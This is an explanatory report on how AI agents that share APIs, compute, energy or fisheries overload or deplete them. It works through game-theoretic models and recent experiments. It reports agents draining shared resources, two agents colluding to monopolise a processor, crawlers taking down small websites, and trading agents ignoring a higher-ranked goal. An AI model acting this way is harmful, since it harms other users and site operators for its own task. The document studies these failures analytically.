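# Individual and collective objectives for AI agents that share infrastructure

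## What is the gap between an agent's reward and the welfare of the system?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps. It plans, acts through tools such as a web browser or a code editor, reads the result and continues. Agents often share infrastructure, such as a model provider, databases, or a pool of processors or electricity. Each works for its own user or on its own part of a larger job. Even when every agent does exactly what its user asked, together they can request more than the infrastructure supplies, use up a stock faster than it regrows, or crowd onto one server while another stands idle.

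*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, send requests to one API (an application programming interface, the channel through which programs use a service). The API has a rate limit, which caps the traffic it accepts per minute. An assistant can send requests as fast as its task allows, or it can hold back. If too many send fast, the provider slows them all down. The assistants don't know one another's identities and have no way to agree on rules, and they make decisions too quickly for users to approve each one. The paper cites a similar, real case on the open web, in which AI crawlers (programs that download training data) sent so many requests to small code-hosting sites that some of the sites went down.

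An agent's *own objective* is what its operator, the person or organisation that deploys it, has told or trained it to achieve. A *collective objective* covers the results of all the agents in the system, or the state of the resource they share. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines one utility function for each agent and another for the system. These definitions do not require an agent's utility and the system's utility to rank outcomes in the same order.

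*Capacity* (C) is the amount of the resource that agents can use in one period without loss of service. *Load* (X) is the total they request in that period, and *overload* means that X exceeds C. C depends on the service. The scheduling program in *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) uses a default of 50 requests a minute for Anthropic's API. Eleven agents sharing one account would then have four or five requests a minute each.

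An *externality* is an effect of one agent's action on others that the agent's own objective does not include. Waiting time is the usual example. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes cloud customers who compete for memory on the same graphics processors. When one customer hoards memory, the others have to wait.

*Welfare*, written W, is here the sum of the agents' payoffs. It measures how well the whole system does, not how anyone feels. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) uses the word in the same sense, for how far a group of agents achieves its objectives.

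In game theory, an *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. The *price of anarchy* is the best welfare the system could reach divided by the welfare at its worst equilibrium. A value of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium achieves the best possible welfare, and a value of 2 means that it achieves half of that.

### Five agents and twenty units

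Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, study a game small enough to work through by hand. Five agents (n = 5) share a resource with capacity C = 20. Each requests an amount x and earns

R = x − (β/n) · max(0, X − C), with β = 1.6.

The first term gives the agent 1 for every unit it requests. The second term is zero as long as the load stays within capacity. Beyond that point each excess unit does 1.6 of damage, and the five agents bear it equally, 0.32 each, whoever caused it. Adding up the five rewards gives the welfare of the system:

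W = X − β · max(0, X − C).

Below capacity there is no gap, because one more unit adds 1 to both the agent's reward and the system's welfare. Above capacity, one more unit also causes 1.6 in damage, which the five agents share equally. The agent that requests the unit gains 1 and loses 0.32, so its reward rises by 0.68. The other four agents lose 0.32 each, or 1.28 together, so welfare changes by 0.68 − 1.28 = −0.6. The requesting agent's reward does not include the 1.28 loss to the others, which is the externality.

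Suppose the five start by dividing the capacity equally, 4 units each, and then move one after another to 5.

| Agents requesting 5 | Load X | Reward of an agent requesting 5 | Reward of an agent requesting 4 | Welfare W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | – | 4.00 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 21 | 4.68 | 3.68 | 19.4 |
| 2 | 22 | 4.36 | 3.36 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 23 | 4.04 | 3.04 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 24 | 3.72 | 2.72 | 17.6 |
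| 5 | 25 | 3.40 | – | 17.0 |

The first agent to raise its request from 4 units to 5 earns 4.68, up from 4.00. Once four agents have done so, all five earn less than 4.00. The last agent still gains by joining them, because its reward rises from 2.72 to 3.40. Once all five request 5 units, an agent that goes back to 4 on its own loses 0.68.

Econlib's encyclopedia entry *The Tragedy of the Commons* describes the spoiling of a commons in two stages. First one selfish user gets ahead, then the restrained users see that they are losing out and give up their restraint. The second stage is unnecessary for the five agents, because each gains from a larger request whatever the others do. Each has a reason to request more without being provoked or even knowing what the others have requested.

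The formula doesn't limit requests to 5 units either. Mumcu and Yilmaz prove that whenever β is smaller than n, every agent makes the largest request it can. The equilibrium, and therefore the price of anarchy, depends on the cap on requests. With a cap of 5 units, welfare is 17 and the price of anarchy is 20/17, about 1.2. With a cap of 8, each agent earns 1.6, welfare is 8 and the price of anarchy is 2.5. With a cap of 10, each agent earns 0.4 and welfare is 2, a tenth of the maximum. At about 10.7 units each, welfare drops below zero and the ratio is no longer meaningful. A cap of 4 would make the equilibrium the same as the best outcome. This is the argument for quotas, though a fixed quota wastes capacity whenever some agents need less than their share.

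With five agents, the gap exists only when β is between 1 and 5, where an extra unit of load above capacity does more damage than good but each agent bears too little of the damage to be deterred. If β were below 1, adding load to an overloaded system would still raise welfare. If β were above 5, each agent's own share of the damage would exceed its benefit of 1, and self-interest alone would hold the load at 20. The incentive to overload the system grows with the number of agents. With 100 agents and the same β, an agent gains 0.984 from one more unit above capacity, while welfare still falls by 0.6. A sufficient social weight (a share of the agent's objective given to group welfare) or a charge for the harm done to others would remove the incentive.

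The model leaves out some things that matter in practice. It assumes that damage grows linearly, whereas a real server may cope well up to some point and then fail for everyone. It also assumes that every unit is worth the same to every agent, so W is 20 whether five agents get 4 units each or one agent gets all 20. A training process does compute the reward R as a number, but for a deployed language model R stands for something like progress on the task, and Mumcu and Yilmaz note that often nobody observes it directly. The equilibrium shows where the incentives lead, but experiments are needed to find out whether agents built on language models end up there.

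### Overload, depletion and bad division of demand

A malfunctioning service can produce much the same error messages from at least three different causes, and the remedy depends on the cause.

In the five-agent game, *overload* within one period is a conflict of interest. The agents know the limit and the next period starts with a fresh 20 units, yet each agent still does better by taking too much. In an example from *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, the period lasts a whole day. An organisation gives a team of agents a pool of API credits and refills it daily. No agent has a reason to save credits, so the pool runs out early and every task stalls, including the tasks of agents that used little. The remedy has to change what an agent gains from a larger request, or make the larger request impossible.

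*Depletion* is a conflict over time. It arises when a resource regrows and what the agents take today reduces what there will be tomorrow. Willis and colleagues use a game of this kind, and with five agents its numbers happen to match the ones above. The stock starts at its maximum of 20, and in each round an agent takes either a restrained share or a double share. If all five are restrained, they take 2 units each, and the remaining 10 units grow back to 20. Each agent then collects 40 over the game's twenty rounds. If all five take double shares in the first round, each gets 4, the stock falls to zero, and nothing grows back in the remaining nineteen rounds.

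A single greedy agent does less damage. It takes 4 units while the others take 2 each, which leaves 8, and the stock recovers to 17.6. A restrained share in the next round is then 1.76 units instead of 2.

In this game, an agent that takes too much also harms its own future, so even an entirely selfish agent may have reason to hold back if it looks far enough ahead. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, calculated this for four electricity users who share a reserve that replenishes itself. Each user maximised only its own service and valued each later round at 95% of the one before. The reserve survived, and ran down only when users gave later rounds less weight. A longer horizon can therefore sometimes protect the reserve without giving agents an objective about the group. But saving benefits an agent only to the extent that the others leave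 in place what it has saved.

*Bad division of demand* can occur even when nobody's interests conflict. On 15 April 2026, Agyemang and colleagues started eleven coding agents at once on a single API key. All eleven worked for the same people, who gained nothing from a collision. Three agents failed, two from reset connections and one from a server error, after using about 45,000 tokens each (tokens are the word fragments providers use to meter language models). The API had enough capacity to serve all eleven in sequence. The other eight happened to spread out their requests, and Agyemang and colleagues judge that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented the three failures.

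This happens easily in a variation on the five-agent example. Divide the 20 units into five time slots of 4 units, and let each agent need any one slot, so that there are exactly enough for everyone. If each agent picks a slot at random, the chance that all five pick different slots is 5!/5⁵, or 3.84%. On average, 1.6 slots stay empty while agents collide in others. Even more slots can stay empty when agents make *correlated choices*, which match more often than independent decisions would. Five copies of one model that read the same input may all pick the first slot, leaving the other four empty every time.

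Even if these agents cared more about one another, they would still not know which slot to take. They need a timetable, a convention or some way to break ties. Agyemang and colleagues used a program between the agents and the API that spaces out requests and retries the ones that fail. In their tests with ten or more agents, it cut the failure rate from 72–100% to 0–18%. Those tests used a simulated server and simulated agents that died at the first error they could not recover from. The conditions were harsh. In the simulated rerun of the April incident, 73% of the unscheduled agents died, compared with 27% in the incident itself. The comparison between versions of the program is more useful than the rates. With only a limit on simultaneous requests, 81.8% of the agents still died in that rerun. Automatic retries helped more than any other single measure.

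In practice, the first test for telling the three cases apart is whether total demand fits within total capacity. If it does and agents still fail, the problem is how capacity is divided among them. If it doesn't, the other two cases differ in whether the resource recovers fully by the next period or remains damaged.

### From fisheries to congestion games

Economists studied this gap long before AI agents existed. In *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, Arthur Pigou distinguished the private net product of an investment, which goes to the investor, from its social net product, which also includes gains and losses to everyone else. Self-interest equalizes private returns across investments, but this maximizes national income only where private and social returns coincide. One reason they diverge, in Pigou's account, is that a person providing a paid service may also do a "disservice"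 to third parties who cannot enforce compensation. In the five-agent game, 0.68 is a private product and −0.6 a social product in this sense. In a separate chapter, Pigou discussed harm among producers of the same commodity, which is closer to the case of agents crowding one API.

Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, applied similar reasoning to fishing. Gordon argued that because no one owns the fish in the sea, the sea yields no economic rent, the surplus that remains after costs, and that this leads to overfishing. Where anyone may fish, newcomers keep arriving until competition has eliminated the surplus. Similarly, when the cap on requests is 10, the five agents reduce a possible surplus of 20 to 2.

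The familiar phrase "the tragedy of the commons" is the title of a 1968 essay by the biologist Garrett Hardin, who imagined herders on an open pasture. Each herder gains the full value of an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) observe that this became the most widely accepted explanation for the overuse of shared resources. The argument was not new, and Hardin credited lectures that William Forster Lloyd gave in the 1830s, though he did not mention Gordon. Karpoff (2021) calls Hardin's essay conceptually flawed, objects to its emphasis on coercion, and contrasts it with the earlier literature on property rights, which includes Gordon's work.

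The political scientist Elinor Ostrom raised a different challenge by studying communities that had kept shared resources going. As Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues summarise her 1990 work, these communities relied on monitoring, on sanctions that grew with repeated offences, and on rules at several levels of organisation. We should therefore expect depletion in a commons without rules, but many commons have rules. The assistants that Willis and colleagues describe start with almost none of these arrangements. They are anonymous and cannot communicate with one another, so they cannot make agreements or build reputations unless somebody provides the means.

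In 1973 Robert Rosenthal described what are now called congestion games, in which each player chooses among shared resources, such as the roads between two towns, and how well each resource serves a player depends on how many players choose it. Rosenthal proved that every such game has at least one equilibrium in which no player randomises. That equilibrium may not be a good one, which is why the price of anarchy is worth calculating. Mumcu and Yilmaz also call their model a congestion game, although their agents choose how much to take from one resource rather than which resources to use.

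### Where accounts of AI risk place the problem

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' goals. *Miscoordination* is failure among agents that share a goal. *Conflict* occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could be better for some of them without being worse for any other. *Collusion* is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, such as price-fixing. They class both the depletion and the overload of a common resource as conflict. One of their examples is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. They also expect companies to deploy agents that use or manage communication networks and web services. Such agents could exhaust these resources or close them off to all but a few powerful users.

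Bad division of demand is mostly a form of miscoordination, but it doesn't fit the definition exactly. Hammond and colleagues apply that term only to agents with identical preferences over outcomes, such as a team that wins or loses together. Eleven coding agents with one operator nearly meet this condition. Five strangers' assistants looking for a free slot do not, because each serves only its own user, though none of them gains from a collision.

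Agents can also collude over a shared resource, and measuring load and capacity may not reveal it. Huang and colleagues had three agents compete for one graphics processor. Each agent had a 10-hour job, and 20 cheap hours were available in total. An agent that had finished a stage of its job could move one other agent to the front of the queue. When an agent gave up nothing by doing this, two of the agents tended to promote each other until the cheap hours were gone, and the third could not finish, even though the processor was never overloaded.

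Reid and colleagues treat the exhaustion of shared resources as a failure of incentives, and list it among the risks that arise when agents from several organisations share an environment. They assign the controls (quotas, prices, automatic throttling) to whoever governs that environment. This seems right when the agents have different operators, but it fits their own example of the daily credits less well, because one organisation owns all the agents in that example and could ration the credits itself.

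Better models will probably reduce some kinds of failure more than others. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They are more pessimistic about conflict, because more capable agents may produce worse outcomes when their goals differ. They also think that aligning each agent with its own user is not enough if the users' interests diverge. This is the case in the five-agent game, where the reward covers the gains and losses of the agent's own user, so an agent that serves that user perfectly will keep requesting more.

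## What happens when each agent is told only to do its own job?

In July 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether agents that look after only their own electricity supply can sustain a shared reserve. Four copies of one language model play electricity users who also generate power. Each has 7.25 kWh to spare by day and needs 10 kWh at night. It can store its surplus in its own battery or put some of it into the reserve. At night it can switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand and ask the reserve for whatever its battery doesn't cover. An agent that stores all its surplus and switches nothing off is normally 2.75 kWh short, which adds up to 11 kWh for all four. If the reserve can't meet the requests, each agent receives the same fraction of what it asked for and buys the rest from the grid at a high price.

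Each agent is told to maintain its own supply "for as long as the run lasts". It is also warned that heavy use lowers the reserve's future capacity for everyone, including itself, but it isn't asked to preserve the reserve or consider the others. The agents cannot communicate. They see the current state of the reserve but not one another's requests, and they have no record of earlier rounds. A run lasts 24 rounds, but the agents don't know this.

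Each day the reserve regrows by

r · S · (1 − S/K),

where S is the energy in the reserve, K is its capacity (60 kWh at first, declining slowly with wear) and r sets the speed. Regrowth is greatest when the reserve is half full, where it equals rK/4, and it stops when the reserve is empty. With r = 0.611, a reserve of 30 kWh gains 9.2 kWh in a day, one of 15 kWh gains 6.9 and one of 5 kWh gains 2.8. Once the reserve falls below half, the decline therefore speeds up.

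The main experiment varied only r, which changed the ratio of demand (11 kWh) to peak regrowth. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured the damage as a *reserve gap*, the fraction by which the reserve falls below half its capacity, averaged over the run. The gap is 0 if the reserve never drops below half and 1 if it is always empty.

At ratios of 0.8 and 1.0, the reserve held and the mean gap was zero for all three model families, except Gemini at 1.0, where it was 0.005. The mean gap ranged from 0.132 to 0.355 at 1.1, and from 0.394 to 0.576 at 1.2. Each family played ten runs per condition, and in every family all the runs at 1.1 had larger gaps than any run at 1.0. At 1.2, the reserve ran practically empty in 29 of 30 runs. The agents bore the cost themselves, since they made more than 93% of their expensive grid purchases in the second half of the run.

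A modest cut in requests would have prevented this. When requests are 1.2 times peak regrowth, they have to fall by a sixth to match it, a cut of about 0.46 kWh per agent per night. If the reserve runs out, each agent loses the whole 2.75 kWh.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed two benchmarks from the same rules to find out what calculating agents would do. In both, a kilowatt-hour from the grid is a loss of 1 and a kilowatt-hour switched off is a loss of 0.5. In the *social planner* benchmark, one planner chooses a single policy for all four users to minimise their combined losses. In the *open access* benchmark, each user minimises its own losses given what the others do, and the solution is an approximate equilibrium. A discount factor sets the weight given to future losses. At 0.95, a loss 14 rounds away counts about half as much as one now, and at 0.90 it counts less than a quarter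 as much.

In the open-access benchmark, the calculation mentioned earlier, purely selfish users keep the reserve going at a factor of 0.95, as does the planner. At 0.90 the selfish users drain it, with gaps close to those of the language models. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that self-interest alone does not explain the depletion, and that the models behave like impatient optimisers.

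### Testing the shortsightedness explanation

Impatience alone doesn't drain the reserve either. At a discount factor of 0.90, the planner who counts everyone's losses still keeps the gap at zero at ratios of 1.1 and 1.2. In these calculations, the reserve drains only when the agent is impatient and its objective leaves out the other users.

The match between the models and the impatient benchmark is also weaker evidence than it looks. The published equations allow a comparison with a simpler rule, which the paper does not report. Under this rule, every agent stores its surplus in its own battery, switches nothing off and requests everything it still lacks, however low the reserve is. The table shows the resulting gaps beside the others. Its last row comes from an extra condition in which the reserve regrows faster (r = 0.90) and demand rises to 16.2 kWh, so that the ratio stays at 1.2.

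| Demand ÷ peak regrowth | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 | Always request the full shortfall | Open access, factor 0.90 | Open access, factor 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1.0 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.000 |
| 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0.582 | 0.582 | 0.000 |
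| 1.2, fast regrowth | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.717 | 0.716 | 0.193 | 0.000 |

Grok's results stay within 0.006 of the simple rule in every row and match the impatient benchmark only where the benchmark and the rule give the same gap. With fast regrowth, the benefits of saving come sooner, so a user with a discount factor of 0.90 saves more and the gap is only 0.193. All three model families had gaps of 0.63 or higher. No single discount factor fits GPT or Gemini across the scarce conditions. Grok's results would fit a factor well below 0.90, which is nearly the same as not planning ahead.

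The rule also explains the good results at a ratio of 1.0. At that ratio, agents that always request their full shortfall finish 24 rounds with a gap of zero, so the models needed no restraint to do the same. Harm begins just above 1.0 because meeting everyone's needs then starts to use up the stock.

Grok's agents did cut back, but only after the shortage began, and a much smaller cut beforehand would have prevented it. At a ratio of 1.2, agents that never switched anything off would have bought about 112 kWh from the grid over the run, but Grok's bought 28. With the reserve empty, they can only have made up the difference by switching off flexible demand.

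Impatience is only one possible cause of this apparent shortsightedness. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't watch the reserve decline. To predict the shortage, an agent had to multiply its own shortfall by four and compare the result with the expected regrowth. An agent might also have expected the others to take whatever it saved. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that limited planning, a poor grasp of regrowth and a failure to coordinate could all produce the same pattern.

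In a repeat of the 1.2 condition with the models set to reason for longer, Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. Its objective was the same, which suggests that poor planning had caused most of the gap. GPT and Grok showed no significant change.

The benchmarks consider only policies that use the same fractions every round, and the search found one approximate equilibrium, so there may be others in which patient users drain the reserve. The experiment also had no group of agents with a collective objective, so it did not measure how much of the damage such an objective would have prevented. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites more direct evidence on foresight from 2025, in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences sustained a shared resource better than shortsighted ones.

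### GovSim and later versions

An earlier paper, *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), introduced GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), in which the prompt gives each agent the goal of maximising its own income "in the long run over many months". Five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then learn what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish stock collapses permanently.

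If five agents catch 10 tons each, they leave 50 tons, which grow back to 100, so each agent can catch 120 tons over the twelve months. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and the game is over. Most of the models tested in 2024 did something close to this. Two other versions of the game use the same mathematics but describe sheep on a pasture or factories polluting a river. Across all three versions, the best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full year in 53% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47%, GPT-4-turbo in 40%, and most of the others in 0%.

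The averages combine versions of the game with very different results. GPT-4o succeeded in all five fishing runs but in only three of the ten others. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves a single quantity, whereas the pasture requires an agent to relate sheep to grass. They also gave the models separate test questions, and models that more often chose a sustainable catch in these questions kept the resource going for longer in the game. This correlation fits an explanation based on reasoning but doesn't establish it, because stronger models tend to do better on most tests.

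Piatti and colleagues then tried *universalization*, the practice in moral philosophy of asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Survival time rose by four months on average. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which they would otherwise have had to work out. The experiment didn't test the limit and the moral framing separately, so the gain can't be attributed to moral reasoning alone.

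*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery test with three runs per setting. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o again kept the fishery going for the full year, as did DeepSeek-V3, which was new to the test. With the smaller models, the fishery collapsed within about two months. With the added sentence, GPT-4o-mini kept it going for twelve months instead of one and Llama-3-8B for twelve instead of two, but the two Llama-2 models still failed in the first month.

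Curvo and colleagues also tested the reverse problem, in which agents sharing a house must clear away rubbish that keeps accumulating. They describe this task as mathematically equivalent to the fishery. Eight of eleven models lasted the full year in every run, compared with three of the same eleven in the fishery. An inability to do the calculation therefore doesn't fully explain the fishery failures. Curvo and colleagues point to loss aversion and to the habit of taking turns at household chores, which the models may have picked up from their training data.

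Groups that mixed models gave less consistent results. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini survived in every run, because the smaller model overfished at first but cut its catch after the others objected. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the group survived in one run in three, and with three, it never survived. Four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini lasted less than four months on average, so a majority of good models did not reliably protect the group.

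Newer models still fail often. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, September 2026) tested eight of them in a harsher fishery. Each of the five agents needs 7 tons a round, 35 for the group, and an agent that falls short with no savings is permanently out of the game. When agents could talk but not make binding rules, all five survived the full twelve rounds in 52.5% of runs if the lake could supply 50 tons a round. That fell to 5% when the lake shrank so that supply over the whole game only just equalled need, and to zero when it shrank further, to a yield of 28 tons. The last result was close to unavoidable, because 28 tons a round cannot feed five agents indefinitely.

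The models failed in different ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 emptied the well-stocked lake in all five runs, usually within three rounds. Mistral Large 3 never overfished that lake, but on average fewer than two of its five agents survived to the end because the others caught too little to live on. GPT-5.4 Mini kept all five agents alive in every run there, and its total catch averaged exactly 7 tons per agent per round. When the lake shrank, all ten of its runs collapsed, after exactly eight rounds in the milder condition and exactly seven in the harsher one. This regularity suggests its agents kept taking what they needed while the supply fell, much as Grok's did with the electricity reserve.

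The fishery is harder still when the agents can't communicate. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without communication, using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. With plain prompting, the agents kept the resource going for an average of 46.5% of the twelve rounds in the fishery, 21.3% on the pasture and 11.7% in the pollution version. These are shares of rounds, so they are not comparable with the survival rates above. Yuan and colleagues also tried three methods that make each agent predict what the others will do. They argue that an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. Their results only partly support this, since one of the prediction methods did worse than plain prompting but the other two did better on average.

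Rehm's well-stocked lake also shows when the threshold from the electricity experiment applies. The fishing agents needed only 70% of what the lake could supply, yet nearly half the runs lost at least one agent. An agent in the electricity experiment could request no more than it lacked that night, which limited demand, but a fishing agent may take as much as the lake holds. Without a limit, a resource can collapse even when it could supply more than the agents need, so comparing need with regrowth predicts harm only if something keeps agents from taking more than they need.

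Many of the models in these experiments are small and cheap, so the failure rates are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. They are still relevant to large deployments, where operators have good reason to choose cheap models.

### Crawlers and small websites

Willis and colleagues describe a case from outside the laboratory in which AI crawlers, competing with one another for data, took down some small code-hosting sites. They say the effect resembled a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a site with requests until it stops responding, but nobody intended it.

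As in the experiments, each program did the job its operator had set, and the damage came from their combined requests. The crawlers' demand also had no natural limit. A person browsing a code-hosting site reads a few pages, whereas a crawler collecting training data can use every page the site has, as fast as the server will send them. In this respect the crawlers are more like the fishing agents than the electricity users.

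Here, crawlers overload the website rather than deplete it like a stock that has to regrow. The code is still there after they copy it, but the server temporarily runs out of capacity to answer requests. The service can recover once the traffic stops, though the people who run the site may still have lost working time and paid for bandwidth, and its users have had to do without it.

The cases also differ in who bears the harm. In the electricity experiment and in GovSim, the agents that drained the resource needed it later, so a more farsighted agent had a selfish reason to hold back. A crawler's operator has much less reason to do so. Once it has copied a site, it may want updates, but it doesn't depend on the site the way the site's own users do. An outage delays the operator somewhat, while the host and its users bear most of the harm. Making the crawler more farsighted would therefore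 do little to protect them. That would require the operator to take their losses into account, compensate them or face a limit on its requests.

The case provides weaker evidence about how language models make decisions than the experiments do, because a crawler can send its requests according to fixed code, without a model deciding on each one. There was also no comparison run in which the same crawlers had a different objective.

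## Does it help to put the system's goal in the prompt?

In the electricity experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the agents drained a reserve that nobody had asked them to preserve. The easiest remedy is to add a collective objective to the prompt, which an operator can do in minutes without retraining the model or changing what an agent gains from a larger request. Reid and colleagues expect this to succeed only partially. They warn that an agent may entirely overlook a sustainability goal that its instructions leave out. But even an agent with an explicit goal may weigh it against short-term gains differently than its operator intended.

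### Five services on one server

Huang and colleagues tested the remedy on a simulated server with a capacity of 20 TFLOPS per round (one TFLOPS is a trillion calculations per second). Five agents share it, and they produce images, text, video, code and speech. In each round an agent requests between 2 and 8 TFLOPS, and the quality of its work rises with the compute it receives. If the load X is 20 or less, every agent gets what it requested. Above 20, the server throttles everyone, which means that it cuts all requests by the same factor:

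compute received = request × (20/X)².

Overload wastes compute because the ratio 20/X is squared. The five agents together receive X · (20/X)², or 400/X, so the more they request, the less the server delivers in total. At a load of 40, it delivers 10, half its capacity.

An agent that pursues only its own quality should still request 8, whatever the others do. Suppose the other four request S in total. Without throttling, a larger request simply brings more compute. With throttling, an agent that requests x receives 400x/(x + S)², and this amount changes with x at the rate

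400(S − x)/(x + S)³.

The rate is positive whenever x is smaller than S. Throttling requires x + S to exceed 20, and x can't exceed 8, so S must then be more than 12 and therefore larger than x. An agent therefore always gains by requesting more. The table shows what happens if the agents start at 4 each and switch to 8 one by one.

| Agents requesting 8 | Load X | Received by an agent requesting 8 | Received by an agent requesting 4 | Total delivered |
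|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | – | 4.00 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 24 | 5.56 | 2.78 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 28 | 4.08 | 2.04 | 14.3 |
| 3 | 32 | 3.13 | 1.56 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 36 | 2.47 | 1.23 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 40 | 2.00 | – | 10.0 |

The first agent to switch gets 5.56 instead of 4, while the other four drop to 2.78 each. The last agent still gains by switching, from 1.23 to 2. When all five request 8, each receives 2, the same as if everyone had requested the minimum. This is the only equilibrium, and the price of anarchy, measured in compute, is 2.

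In principle, a prompt could solve the problem completely. The argument for requesting 8 applies only to agents that try to maximize their own quality, and a prompt can give them a different goal. If all five tried to maximize the total compute delivered, requesting 4 each would be an equilibrium, because a larger request by any one agent would trigger throttling and a smaller one would leave capacity idle.

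Huang and colleagues compared three prompts with the same two goals, high task quality and a total load within capacity. The own-task-first prompt made quality the primary goal, the system-first prompt made avoiding throttling the primary goal, and the third did not rank the goals. After each round, the agents received a report on the allocations and cuts.

The system-first and unordered prompts both led to less throttling than the own-task-first prompt, but neither eliminated it. Some agents kept their requests high and left the others to cut back. Huang and colleagues measure lost efficiency as the fraction the server cuts from each request, 1 − (20/X)², where X is the total load. A single agent requesting 8 while the rest request 4 brings the load to 24, and the server then cuts each request by 31%. At a load of 40, it cuts each request by 75%.

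They attribute the remaining throttling to the agents' incentives, which the prompts left unchanged. This is plausible, since an agent gets 39% more compute by raising its request from 4 to 8 while the others hold back. But even an agent that put the system first would have had difficulty avoiding throttling, because that depends on all five agents' requests and they had no way to agree on who should request how much. If the other four request 18 in total, the fifth must request only 2, and if they request more than that, it can't prevent throttling at all. The experiment doesn't show how much of the failure came from self-interest and how much from not knowing what the others would request.

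The evidence is also thin. Each run lasted five rounds, with three repetitions per prompt. All three prompts mentioned throttling, so the comparison shows the effect of ranking the goals, not of adding a collective objective to a prompt that had none. The measure also ignores waste from excessive caution. Five agents requesting 2 each would get a perfect score with half the server idle. Huang and colleagues do not say which model they used in this test. Elsewhere in the paper they used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all far behind current systems.

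Another of their experiments casts doubt on whether agents follow a ranking of goals at all. A team of three trading agents had to protect the user's capital first and follow the user's initial instructions second. The user had told them never to sell a certain stock in half of the twelve runs, and to hold a stock until a rumoured takeover went through in the other half. The news then got steadily worse for both plans, but the team changed course early in only one run. The agents may have usually followed the lower-ranked instruction because it specified an action, such as "never sell", while "protect the capital" specified only a result.

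General appeals to the group's interest had mixed results as well. In another test, three agents had to divide up the steps of a project, which would fail if any step went unclaimed, including the badly paid ones. Their prompts combined a reward-seeking personality with an instruction to consider the system's interest. In 9 of 18 trials, some steps were still unclaimed after five rounds, although each agent could see what the agents before it had claimed.

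### When helping costs nothing

In the compute test, an agent that serves the group gives up some of its own compute. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes that sacrifice. Ten copies of one model work side by side for 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information spread among them. Each agent always has two open tasks, and each task requires four pieces, mostly held by other agents. A public directory lists who has what. Agents can send as many messages as they like without penalty, and an agent that sends a piece of information also keeps it.

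A completed task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it. If agent i completes kᵢ tasks, its own payoff and the welfare of the system are

Rᵢ = 10,000 · kᵢ and W = R₁ + R₂ + … + R₁₀.

Sending a piece of information leaves the sender's R unchanged and raises W if the recipient can use it, so a selfish agent would be indifferent between sending and withholding. The prompt should lead agents to send, because it sets the goal of "maximizing the system's overall revenue" and asks them to cooperate. The setup therefore tests whether a model acts on a collective objective when its own payoff is the same either way. Unlike a commons, it has no resource that can run out.

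Yadav and colleagues wrote a simple program to find the most tasks the agents could complete. It requests every missing piece, sends whatever others request and submits each task as soon as it can. It completed 204 tasks on average. We would expect about 200, since ten agents can each finish two tasks every two rounds, and a few more become possible as information spreads.

They then automated one half of the exchange at a time to test whether agents were unable or unwilling to cooperate. With automatic requests, the system asks for every missing piece for each agent, so low output suggests that agents aren't sending what they hold. With automatic sending, every request gets a truthful answer, so low output means that agents fail to ask for what they need or to submit finished work. Two other conditions kept the goal and added either an explicit procedure or a small payment for sharing. The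 table gives output in each condition as a percentage of the 204-task ceiling.

| Model | Goal only | Automatic requests | Automatic sending | Goal and procedure | Goal and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 75 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
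| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
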